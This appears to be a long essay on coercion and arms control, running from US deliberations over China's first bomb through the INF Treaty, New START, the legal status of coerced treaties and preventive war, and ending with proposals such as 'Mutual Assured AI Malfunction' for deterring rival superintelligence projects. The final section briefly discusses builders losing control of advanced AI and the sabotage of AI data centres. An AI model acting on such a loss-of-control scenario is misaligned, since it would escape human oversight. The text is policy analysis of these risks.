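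In July 1963 Kennedy's envoy Averell Harriman went to Moscow to complete the test-ban treaty. Kennedy told him to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev wasn't interested. He said having the bomb would make China more restrained, because countries without one shouted the loudest. He could also hardly plot against another communist government while competing with it for the loyalty of communists elsewhere.

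The historian Lawrence Freedman doubts that Kennedy was pressing for a military strike. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later dismissed the discussions as talk, but Burr and Richelson show that planning went further. The Joint Chiefs prepared a plan for conventional air attacks, and the CIA agreed with Taiwan to study commando raids. Kennedy asked whether aircraft could deliver 300 to 500 men to a plant as remote as the one at Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down.

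### Why Washington held back

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the most careful arguments against an attack. In October 1963 he concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could devastate China and China could not do the same to the United States. He also recognised that the bomb had "direct military value" to China as a deterrent, according to the National Security Archive. In April 1964 he estimated that destroying the plants might gain four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground, and it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

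Johnson also warned that the United States might not know where all the plants were. American intelligence expected China to use plutonium and thought Baotou had a reactor to produce it. In fact Baotou processed uranium, and the first Chinese bomb used highly enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou. Johnson thought that plant was unfinished and perhaps could never be finished, but it had produced its first satisfactory material three months before he completed his study. He considered a commando raid on Baotou feasible, but it would have left Lanzhou untouched.

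On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided to let China test a bomb rather than attack without provocation or Soviet support. *Memorandum of Discussion at Luncheon* (McCone, 1964) records that Secretary of State Dean Rusk considered the test inevitable and saw no policy value in knowing its date. Bundy again approached the Soviet ambassador, who took a Chinese bomb for granted. Johnson was also running for election as the candidate of peace. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

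The episode shows how a target's ability to retaliate, even without nuclear weapons, can discourage a coercer from making a threat. It doesn't show how China would have answered an ultimatum, because the United States never issued one. Burr and Richelson judge that an attack would have done far more harm than good, and China's later caution supports their judgment.

The Soviet Union threatened China's nuclear plants in August 1969, during fighting on their border. China had already tested a hydrogen bomb. It agreed to border talks that autumn but gave up none of its nuclear programme.

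### From Cuba to the test ban

In October 1962, Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba under threat of invasion. In return, the United States publicly promised not to invade the island and secretly promised to remove its missiles from Turkey. Fidel Castro refused to let UN inspectors into Cuba, so Soviet sailors uncovered the missiles on the decks of their ships for American aircraft and warships to count. The settlement combined a threat with concessions and a way to check compliance from outside Cuba.

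The American and Soviet governments had frightened each other badly. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct communications link, and in August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Kennedy had wanted to ban underground tests too, but they were hard to distinguish from earthquakes, so his negotiators wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. Khrushchev would accept only three.

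The negotiators avoided this disagreement by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. Aircraft and monitoring stations outside the Soviet Union could detect the other kinds, so the least inspection that would reassure the Americans (A in the discussion of the Baruch Plan) fell almost to zero. But the treaty did little to stop weapons development, since both countries carried out more tests after signing it than before.

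The Cuban crisis also encouraged the Soviet Union to build more missiles. A Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, reportedly warned an American counterpart that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again. The Soviet force of intercontinental missiles grew from a few dozen in 1962 to about 1,500 a decade later. This buildup was a serious drawback of successful coercion, although the rough equality it produced made later agreements easier to design.

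### A bargain to restrain other countries

China's test made American officials worry that India and Japan would want bombs of their own. President Johnson appointed a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defence. In January 1965 it recommended a non-proliferation treaty but did not endorse attacks on China. Rusk had doubts about the policy and encouraged a study of a "nuclear weapons bank" that India could draw on in a confrontation with China.

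The Soviet Union wanted above all to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands. Once the United States had abandoned the Multilateral Force, the two governments could agree on a text, and in August 1967 they submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman compare part of this arrangement to a cartel. The superpowers had learned that new nuclear states disrupted their alliances, so they cooperated to coerce governments that refused to join or broke the rules. They could not coerce every country, so most had to comply voluntarily in return for the treaty's benefits. That left few enough holdouts for the superpowers to police.

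The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated over South Africa's nuclear programme in 1977. In August the Soviet government told Washington that it had found what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert, and American satellites confirmed the finding. The United States and other Western governments pressed South Africa, which abandoned the planned test but continued its weapons programme.

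Coe and Vaynman find support for their theory in data on how the superpowers treated countries that stayed out of the treaty or violated it, and conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation. Their argument helps explain why the treaty could restrain countries that a single coercer might not have. A government cannot easily play one great power against the other if both want it to disarm. Syria, by contrast, later had Russia to protect it from punishment. But the superpowers' cooperation had limits, since the United States tolerated Israel's bomb and made an exception for Pakistan in the 1980s.

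The historian Francis Gavin gives the United States a more independent role in *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015). He argues that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons was a central American aim throughout the nuclear age, alongside containing the Soviet Union and promoting an open world economy. American governments pursued it with treaties, alliances, sanctions and sometimes threats of force. Gavin's account explains why they kept pressing even allies such as West Germany and Taiwan, while Coe and Vaynman better explain why Moscow helped.

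### Missile defence as a bargaining chip

The superpowers also began to limit some of their own weapons. During the 1960s the Soviet Union built a defence against ballistic missiles around Moscow. American officials worried that such defences would lead both countries to build more missiles, since a government can try to overcome interceptors by adding warheads. In June 1967 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, made this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who thought it strange to object to defensive weapons.

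Three months later McNamara announced a limited American system. In 1969 President Nixon redesigned it, named it Safeguard and argued that he needed it as something to trade in arms talks. The Senate let the programme continue by a single vote. In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each country two defended sites with no more than 100 interceptors at each. They reduced this to one site each in 1974. Each side could check compliance by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites or hide evidence from them.

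The order of events gives the bargaining-chip argument some support. Kosygin resisted limits when only the Soviet Union was building a defence, and Soviet negotiators became eager for them after the United States had started its own. Supporters often note that the Soviet foreign minister announced his government's willingness to talk three days after the Senate voted money for the American system on 24 June 1968, but a government as slow as Brezhnev's is unlikely to have reversed its policy that quickly. The change may also have come because Soviet missile forces were catching up with American ones and Soviet officials had had time to consider McNamara's argument.

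A weapon works as a bargaining chip only if its owner is willing to give it up. In 1970 the United States began putting several independently aimed warheads on each missile, partly to overwhelm Soviet defences. It continued after a 1972 treaty limited those defences, and the Soviet Union did the same. In 1973 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, supported a long-range cruise missile partly to have something to trade, then found the Pentagon reluctant to give it up. By the time negotiators want to trade a weapon, the armed forces may have plans for it and workers' jobs may depend on it.

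### NATO's missiles and the treaty of 1987

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the strongest case that pressure can work on a rival of equal strength. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of western Europe. On 12 December 1979 NATO ministers decided to deploy 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983. At the same time they offered talks to limit such missiles on both sides, so Moscow had four years to negotiate before the deployment began.

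In November 1981 President Reagan proposed that the United States cancel its planned missile deployment in western Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20s and its older missiles of similar range. Moscow refused to give up missiles it already had to prevent a deployment that might never happen. Huge protests in western Europe gave it some reason to hope that NATO governments would back out. The governments went ahead, and on 23 November 1983, as the first Pershing II missiles arrived in West Germany, Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks.

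The Soviet Union responded by moving more short-range missiles into East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Its leaders feared that Pershings could hit command posts in the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes. Earlier that November, during a NATO exercise called Able Archer, Soviet commanders had placed some nuclear-capable aircraft on higher alert. Historians dispute how close this came to a crisis.

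The walkout won Moscow nothing, and in January 1985 its foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed to new talks. Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March. At first he insisted that any missile deal also limit Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, but in February 1987 he dropped that condition. On 8 December he and Reagan signed a treaty banning all their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional.

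By June 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles, of which 1,846 were Soviet. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited former bases at short notice and were stationed for 13 years outside a missile factory in each country. When Gorbachev's negotiators accepted very intrusive inspection, American intelligence officials and arms companies worried about Soviet inspectors at American plants, and Washington reduced its demands. Both sides had to weigh the benefits of verification against the risk of exposing their own secrets.

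### The build-up and Gorbachev's change of policy

Western supporters of the deployment say it forced Moscow to agree. Soviet leaders had rejected Reagan's offer while the American missiles were only a plan, and accepted similar terms once the missiles were in place. They had also returned to the talks before Gorbachev took office. In his memoirs, Gorbachev called the SS-20 deployment an unforgivable adventure and compared the Pershings to a pistol held to his country's head.

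The political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen challenged this account in *Did "Peace through Strength" End the Cold War?* (1991). He put more weight on the change in Soviet thinking under Gorbachev, who no longer believed that frightening its neighbours made his country safer. The deployment had not persuaded the previous Soviet leaders to accept the terms. Gorbachev also made concessions that American weapons did not force on him. In December 1988, for example, he announced that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops.

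Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000) that as the Soviet economy declined, the cost of competing with the West made retreat attractive and helps explain why new ideas won support. This is also an argument about pressure, but the pressure came from decades of rivalry and poor economic performance, and a few hundred missiles in Europe were only a small part of it.

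A simple condition separates the effects of the missiles and the change of policy. Let H be the harm the Soviet government expects from the American missiles, V the value it places on its own, and M what it loses by admitting inspectors. It accepts a treaty that removes both sets of missiles if

H > V + M

The deployment raised H, while Gorbachev's policy lowered V and M. The values below are invented.

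| Illustrative case | H | V | M | Soviet choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981, American missiles only planned | 0 | 40 | 30 | Refuses |
| 1984, missiles in place, old policy | 50 | 40 | 30 | Refuses |
| 1987, missiles in place, new policy | 50 | 20 | 10 | Accepts |
| 1987, new policy but no American missiles | 0 | 20 | 10 | Refuses |

With these numbers, the treaty needed both the deployment and the change of policy. The last row is the most doubtful, because a leader who thought the SS-20s made his country less safe might have scrapped some of them anyway. The deployment probably did make an equal ban easier to agree, since it gave Gorbachev something to show his generals in return. But Brezhnev's generation seems unlikely to have accepted the same inspections.

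### Building weapons and threatening to attack

Russell wanted the West to go to war if the Soviet Union refused his proposed ultimatum, whereas NATO threatened only to install its missiles, and Moscow could respond by adding its own. NATO's threat was therefore easier to carry out, and after the Soviet refusal in 1983, both sides could still negotiate again in 1985. But an arms build-up can lead to war through fear or accident, as the alarm over Able Archer showed.

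The two kinds of pressure also differ in the assurances that come with them. A state that disarms under threat of attack has to trust a coercer that keeps its bombers. Under the INF Treaty, the United States destroyed the missiles that had put pressure on Moscow, while Soviet inspectors watched. Both countries kept other weapons that could reach each other, so the Soviet Union could still retaliate. If either country left the treaty, the other could rebuild its missiles too. The agreement could therefore survive the removal of the missiles that had helped to produce it, and it outlasted the Soviet Union by almost 28 years.

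### How the agreements ended

Many of the limits disappeared as governments came to value them less. President George W. Bush wanted missile defences against countries such as North Korea, and took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. In 2014 the American government accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. American officials also complained that the treaty did not limit China's missiles. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019.

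| Agreement | What it limited | Main means of checking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Detection from outside | Still in force |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | Satellites | United States withdrew in 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles of 500 to 5,500 km range | Satellites, and inspectors until 2001 | United States withdrew in 2019 |
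| New START, 2010 | Deployed long-range warheads, missiles and bombers | Satellites, data exchanges and up to 18 inspections a year | Expired in February 2026 |

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, but said Russia would respect the numerical limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

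No replacement followed. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) says that President Trump turned down Putin's offer to keep the main limits while they negotiated, and that in December there were still no talks with Russia or China. On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control negotiations, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

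The American government wants any new treaty to include China. China refuses, saying its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that China had about 600 warheads, compared with about 3,700 in the American military stockpile and 4,300 in the Russian one. In October Russia's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called talks urgent but said that they could not ignore British and French weapons, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*.

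These positions could become impossible to reconcile if the governments turned them into demands for equality. Let U, R and C be the numbers of American, Russian and Chinese warheads, and F the British and French total. Suppose Washington insisted on matching Russia and China together, so that U ≥ R + C, and Moscow insisted on matching the United States and its allies, so that R ≥ U + F. Adding the two conditions gives

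0 ≥ C + F

Both demands could be met only if China, Britain and France had no warheads. Neither government has formally stated its demand this way, but the arithmetic shows why a ceiling is harder to agree on when more countries join the talks.

The Arms Control Association proposes that the five main nuclear powers begin by freezing the size of their forces and promising not to add warheads to existing missiles. A freeze would avoid the argument over equal numbers, though China would have to stop expanding while it was still far behind. Satellites could count missile silos and submarines, but they cannot show how many warheads a missile carries, which inspectors used to check in person under New START.

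## Law and legitimacy of agreements made under threat

The United States and the Soviet Union could each have refused the arms treaties they signed. A weaker state that signs under threat of bombing has much less choice, and under modern international law some treaties signed this way are void.

### The rule against coerced treaties

Before the First World War, a peace treaty bound the loser no matter how the winner had obtained it. Rasmussen (2025), in *Lawful Ends to Unlawful Wars*, recalls how the eighteenth-century jurist Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui justified this rule. He argued that if a state could not count on its enemy to keep a peace treaty, it could be safe only by destroying that enemy.

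In 1928 governments signed a pact in Paris that outlawed war as a way to settle disputes. When Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, the United States refused to recognise the result, and the League of Nations Assembly told its members not to recognise any treaty brought about in violation of the pact. The Munich Agreement of 1938, which forced Czechoslovakia to give up the Sudetenland, showed that a coerced treaty might not prevent another attack.

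Article 52 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) voids any treaty procured by a threat or use of force that violates the UN Charter. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified the convention, but in 1973 the International Court of Justice treated the rule as binding on all states. Rasmussen places the rule's origin between the founding of the League of Nations and the ratification of the Charter, so it was probably already law when Russell proposed his ultimatum in 1947. If Soviet leaders had yielded, they could have argued that they had no obligations to the new authority.

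At the Vienna conference that adopted the convention, 19 African, Asian and Latin American governments wanted "force" to include economic and political pressure. Western delegates thought this so vague that a poor country could use it to back out of almost any unequal agreement. The conference left the rule unchanged and adopted a separate declaration condemning such pressure, which Just Security, an online law journal, describes as non-binding.

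Article 52 therefore does not cover some of the most effective methods of coercion. The United States threatened to withhold reactor credits from South Korea and considered withdrawing its troops from West Germany, but neither was a threat of force. The article does not cover sanctions either.

### Coercion the Charter allows

Article 52 applies only to unlawful force. The Charter forbids both threats and attacks except, as Just Security explains, in self-defence against an armed attack or when the Security Council authorises force under Chapter VII. The council can also impose obligations without a state's consent, as it did on Iraq in Resolution 687. Article 75 of the convention adds that an aggressor cannot use the convention to escape treaty obligations arising from lawful measures against its aggression. A coalition may therefore make a defeated invader disarm, but a state that starts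 an unlawful war may not force its victim to disarm.

The American threat against Syria in 2013 is hard to fit into either exception, because Syria had not attacked the United States and the council had not authorised force. But Resolution 2118 then required Syria to disarm, so its obligation no longer depended on a signature given under threat. Verfassungsblog (2025) argues that the council can even validate a treaty that Article 52 would otherwise make void.

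Chapter VII of the UN Charter offers a lawful way to coerce a country like Iraq but not a great power such as the Soviet Union, because the permanent members of the Security Council can veto measures under it.

### Would a settlement with Iran be valid?

An agreement signed after an unlawful attack is not necessarily void, because Article 52 also requires a causal link between the force and the agreement. In *Bombs for Bargains*, Najandimanesh (2026), who teaches law in Tehran, argues that force must have had a "decisive influence" on the state's decision to sign, though it need not have been the only reason. He cites Trump's threat to bomb Iran the next day if it refused a deal. According to Just Security, most legal experts think the United States had no lawful ground for its February 2026 attack, though the State Department's legal adviser disagrees.

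Najandimanesh leaves open whether a future treaty would be void, while the University of Birmingham's *Does the US negotiate in good faith with Iran* (2026) concludes that it would. A state has no will in the sense a person does, so scholars instead ask whether the terms match the attacker's war aims, according to Völkerrechtsblog. Limits on Iranian enrichment would match those aims closely. But Iran accepted strict limits in 2015, before anyone had bombed its enrichment plants, and the United States could cite this as evidence that bombing did not procure any new limits.

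Lawyers also disagree about who may contest the validity of a coerced treaty. Najandimanesh thinks such a treaty is automatically void, and that even the coerced state cannot make it valid by accepting it later. Practice Source's *A Legal Framework for a Russia-Ukraine Peace Agreement* interprets the convention as letting only the coerced state object, so it may choose not to.

A government content with the settlement would probably stay silent, but one that wanted to resume enrichment would have a legal argument for leaving. It would have to reject the whole treaty, because the convention does not allow a coerced treaty to be split into valid and invalid parts. The treaty would therefore be weakest when the coercing state most needed to rely on it. Iran would still be bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which it ratified in 1970 without a threat of war.

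### Is it ever right to strike first?

The moral case for preventive force extends the right of self-defence. Hardly anyone disputes that a state may defend itself, or that it may do so before the first blow. The case then rests on the claim that the likelihood and severity of an attack matter more than how soon it would come. On this view, if waiting would make defence impossible, a state may act years ahead, provided its government can identify the danger reliably.

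The philosopher Michael Walzer argues that a rival's growing strength does not justify attacking it, because the rival has not yet done anything to lose its right to be left alone. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he allows a first strike against a "sufficient threat", which requires an evident intention to do harm, active preparations that make the intention dangerous, and a situation in which waiting greatly increases the risk. He thought Israel's attack in 1967 met this standard. Iran in June 2025 is a harder case, since it had uranium that could be further enriched to weapons grade but, according to American intelligence, its leaders had not given an order to build a bomb.

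Dipert (2021) defends some preventive wars. He thinks it is debatable whether international law forbids all of them, and argues that a legal ban would not settle whether they are morally wrong.

David Luban takes a position between these two in *Preventive War* (2004). He judges rules by their results, and thinks a general permission for preventive war would make wars too frequent and routine. Rivals usually look dangerous to each other, so each could claim a right to attack. But he makes an exception for "rogue states", which he identifies by their militarism, an ideology that favours violence, a record of using it, and a growing capacity to do serious harm.

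An invented example shows why the restriction matters. Suppose there are 200 rival governments, of which 10 will attack if left alone. Officials correctly identify 8 of the 10, but also mistake 19 of the 190 harmless governments for aggressors. A preventive war does 40 units of harm and a later war does 100. Under a general permission, preventive wars against the 8 aggressors avoid 8 × 60 = 480 units of harm, but needless wars against the 19 harmless governments cause 19 × 40 = 760. Now suppose only 20 governments, including all 10 aggressors, count as rogue states. If officials again identify 8 aggressors and misjudge just one of the other 10 governments, they avoid the same 480 units of harm and cause only 40 through needless war.

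This result depends on the label being accurate. If only two of the 20 rogue governments would have attacked, and officials identify both but wrongly expect an attack from half of the rest, the exception saves 120 and wastes 360. Iraq's government in 2003 was militaristic and had invaded its neighbours, and American officials wrongly believed it also had growing stocks of forbidden weapons.

The permission also gives any government that expects to be on the list a reason to hide its plants, hurry to build a deterrent, or strike first in a crisis. Shue (2005) agreed with Luban that the Bush administration's policy of "preemption" was really preventive war, and argued that it made the world more dangerous. Luban's exception is easier to defend if someone other than the attacker decides when it applies.

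### A proposal to hold attackers accountable

Russell's conditions for a justifiable war did not specify who would judge whether they had been met. Buchanan and Keohane (2004) propose an answer in *The Preventive Use of Force*. They begin from the basic human rights of all people, including those in the country under attack, and conclude that preventive force can be justified only within institutions that hold its supporters and opponents to account.

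Under one proposal, a government that wants to attack must first present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to accept a later review. If the council refuses, the government may take its case to a coalition of democratic states, so a single veto isn't final. After an attack, an impartial commission examines whether the danger was real. If the danger was not real, the attackers face penalties, such as paying compensation for the damage. If it was, the states that refused to support them must share the cost.

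The penalty makes a government need stronger evidence before it attacks. Let w be its estimate of the chance that the danger is real, V the value of removing a real danger, E the cost of the war and P the penalty for being wrong. It gains by attacking only if

wV > E + (1 − w)P

If V is 50, E is 20 and there is no penalty, it attacks whenever w is above 0.4. A penalty of 40 raises the threshold to two-thirds. Making opponents share the cost works in the other direction, by giving them a reason to examine the evidence before refusing.

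The usual objection is that great powers would never submit to such a scheme. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States owed Nicaragua reparations for mining its harbours and supporting rebels. The United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a UN Security Council resolution calling for compliance. A great power that had just invaded a country would also control the sites the commission needed to inspect. If the scheme had existed when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, it is hard to see who could have made the United States pay compensation.

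Security Council approval has some value to a great power. Other governments paid most of the American costs of the 1991 Gulf War, which the council had authorised. A government planning a long occupation might accept a review in return for that kind of help, but one planning a few nights of air strikes, as in June 2025, would have little to gain.

Better procedures would not satisfy every critic. *Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005) objects to the moral claim that preventive force may sometimes be justified, and even if a fair committee voted for force, the target would still have attacked nobody. Buchanan and Keohane later suggested, in *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, that a democracy could authorise other states in advance to intervene if someone overthrew its government. Like the punishments in the Baruch Plan, this would apply only to states that had agreed to it,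 so it could not be used against a government that refused to join.

### Does consent make control last?

A regime that its members accept freely is fairer than one imposed by force, but it may not last longer. A sceptic can argue that states obey unequal rules only while stronger states force them to. The NPT is a good test of this claim because it has separate rules for five nuclear powers. Many of the other members say the five have broken their promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members had less leverage to enforce that promise after 1995, when they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely.

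The treaty's review conference of April and May 2026 gave them more to complain about. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five nuclear powers, despite their other quarrels, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the final draft omitted earlier language on the urgency of disarmament, a successor to New START, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. The other members did defeat an American attempt to remove support for the nuclear test-ban treaty.

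The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. The immediate obstacle was a statement that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. American diplomats insisted on it, but Iran rejected it and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and did not put the text forward for adoption.

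Observers disagree about how much this failure reveals about the treaty. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes it to a deadlock over one regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* argues that the treaty keeps its legal force but loses political legitimacy because the nuclear powers demand restraint from others while modernising their own arsenals. The dispute over Iran explains the deadlock better, since the five nuclear powers had already weakened the disarmament text and the United States was prepared to accept the result. But many other members would have been dissatisfied with that text even if they had adopted it.

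If the sceptic is right, members under little pressure should eventually leave or start building weapons. This has rarely happened. North Korea, which was under more pressure than most, is the only country to have announced its withdrawal. Ireland, New Zealand, Mexico, Brazil, Egypt and South Africa jointly criticised the nuclear powers' inflexibility after the 2026 conference, but all six remain members, and Ireland and New Zealand do so without any threat of bombing. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) sharply criticises the five nuclear powers but still calls the treaty's record in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons impressive.

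States may stay in the treaty for reasons other than thinking it fair, however. Some never wanted a bomb, others rely on American protection, and sanctions may deter a few from leaving. Complaints about unfairness have had a more visible effect on inspection than on membership. Brazil and Egypt have long declined to accept the additional protocol. Brazil cites the lack of progress on disarmament, and Egypt cites Israel's refusal to join the treaty. A sense of unfairness may therefore make stronger controls harder to obtain, even if it leaves existing obligations intact.

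Germany comes closest to a direct comparison between imposed and negotiated limits. It evaded the limits imposed in 1919 but kept those it negotiated in 1954. However, the later limits came with an alliance that protected Germany, so their success does not show how long it would have kept them through consent alone.

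## Coercion in proposals to control advanced AI

Russell's case for an ultimatum assumed that one country briefly held a decisive weapon. Some researchers now expect advanced AI to create a similar moment. They fear that the first country to build superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at almost every mental task, will use it to invent weapons that overwhelm its rivals. They also fear that the builders could lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, including their own country.

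Nobody knows whether either fear is justified. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) think it is far from clear that AI could give any country a lasting decisive advantage, since that country would also have to reduce the harm from nuclear retaliation to a level it could bear. They add that foreign governments might still act on the fear of such an advantage. A government that thinks its rival is about to win can negotiate, threaten, attack or accept the result, as the United States could in 1946.

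Developers train a modern AI system by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust billions of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run the system on far fewer chips. Most proposals for control therefore focus on the chips and the large data centres that house them.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, proposes relying on threats. Three Americans wrote it: Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect great powers to disable any rival project that might give its owner dominance or escape its owner's control. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

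They think it already exists without any treaty, because a large AI project is hard to protect. Missiles can reach a data centre above ground. A data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long to build, push total spending into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

The threatened responses escalate from spying to hidden sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres or their power supply, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes are probably unnecessary. They want governments to explain these steps to each other in advance, build data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against missiles.

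In Schelling's terms, MAIM's threat to disable a project if it goes too far is deterrence, and carrying out the threat is brute force. Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to use the threat as leverage to demand inspection, which is compellence. A government whose data centres only run consumer services would have a reason to open them to inspectors, so that nobody attacks them by mistake.

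Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually do the inspecting, though they call the idea speculative. An AI system could examine code on the spot and report only whether the site was creating a forbidden model, whereas a human inspector would remember other things he had seen. If both sides trusted the system, it would therefore raise S, the most inspection a country can safely allow. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention off-switches under joint control. They do not intend the standoff to last for decades.

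They have little faith in a voluntary halt, because each government would suspect the others of secret work, and they write that states will go back on treaties without the threat of force. As a precedent for preventive action, they say that Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. They omit his ultimatum, the part of his policy most like their own, since he too wanted to threaten a rival into accepting control.

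### What a rival could observe

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis, accepts that states will take action but doubts that MAIM would deter them. His test for deterrence draws partly on the work of Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Under this test, the deterring state needs a line that it can monitor and explain, and that its rival must cross to achieve its goal. The threat must also be credible, and the threatened harm must outweigh what the rival would gain.

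Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working a hundred times as fast as a person. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year.

Abecassis objects that companies automate research gradually, so there may be no particular day on which a company crosses the line. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often improve a model after training by giving it new tools. A foreign government would have to judge all this from outside, and it might have very little time to respond if the recursion is fast.

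Hendrycks and Khoja reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025) that most projections allow months or years between the start of recursive self-improvement by AI and superintelligence. They also deny that deterrence needs an exact line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has tested them. Governments could start with a vague line and clarify it in talks.

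The comparison with cyberattacks is weak on the most important point, which is how easily a rival could detect a violation. Everyone would notice if the American power grid failed, but a company could automate its research in secret. A vague red line can deter a country only if that country expects its rival to notice a violation.

Abecassis also thinks the plan for securing inspections is circular, because a government is supposed to obtain inspections by making a threat but needs inspections to know when to carry it out. The government could avoid this problem by threatening assets unrelated to dangerous AI, but he thinks states would resist such blackmail and distrust whatever they learned through it.

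Hendrycks and Khoja answer that spying can come first. In 2025 they described security at most AI companies as remarkably lax. But the companies might improve it, and *Superintelligence Strategy* itself urges them to keep weights away from terrorists. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI research agenda, point out that the acceptable range of security is narrow. Security has to be good enough to keep out criminals and terrorists, yet poor enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage the project.

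### Whether sabotage would cause lasting delay

A developer that discovers sabotage can restart from an earlier saved copy of its model. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet, the virus that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, which he admits are a small sample, American and Chinese players regularly slowed each other's projects through sabotage but never stopped them.

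Suppose a project needs 12 months of work, and a rival attacks it twice a year, destroying three months' work each time. The project makes a net gain of six months' work a year, so it takes two years instead of one. To stop it for good, the attacker would have to destroy work as fast as the developers produce it, for as long as they keep trying.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, make a related objection. A government that gives up its project under threat loses the project, and a government that goes ahead and suffers sabotage also loses the project. It may therefore see little reason to stop. Let D be the gain from winning the race, f the chance that sabotage fails, and J whatever the government would lose by trying and failing that it would have kept by stopping. It stays out only if

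(1 − f)J > fD

If D is 100 and sabotage fails one time in ten, J must be more than about 11. If sabotage fails half the time, J must be more than 100. If the sabotage affects only the project, J is small because it is mainly wasted money. The attacker must then be almost certain to succeed, or must threaten something else as well.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A government determined to race would have to spend heavily to protect its project, leaving less for research, and its refusal to talk would reveal its intentions. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods might also push it towards safer ones. They hope only to delay dangerous development for some years, until states can move to verified limits. This aim is more defensible, but the delay would help only if governments used it to negotiate.

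### The danger of escalation

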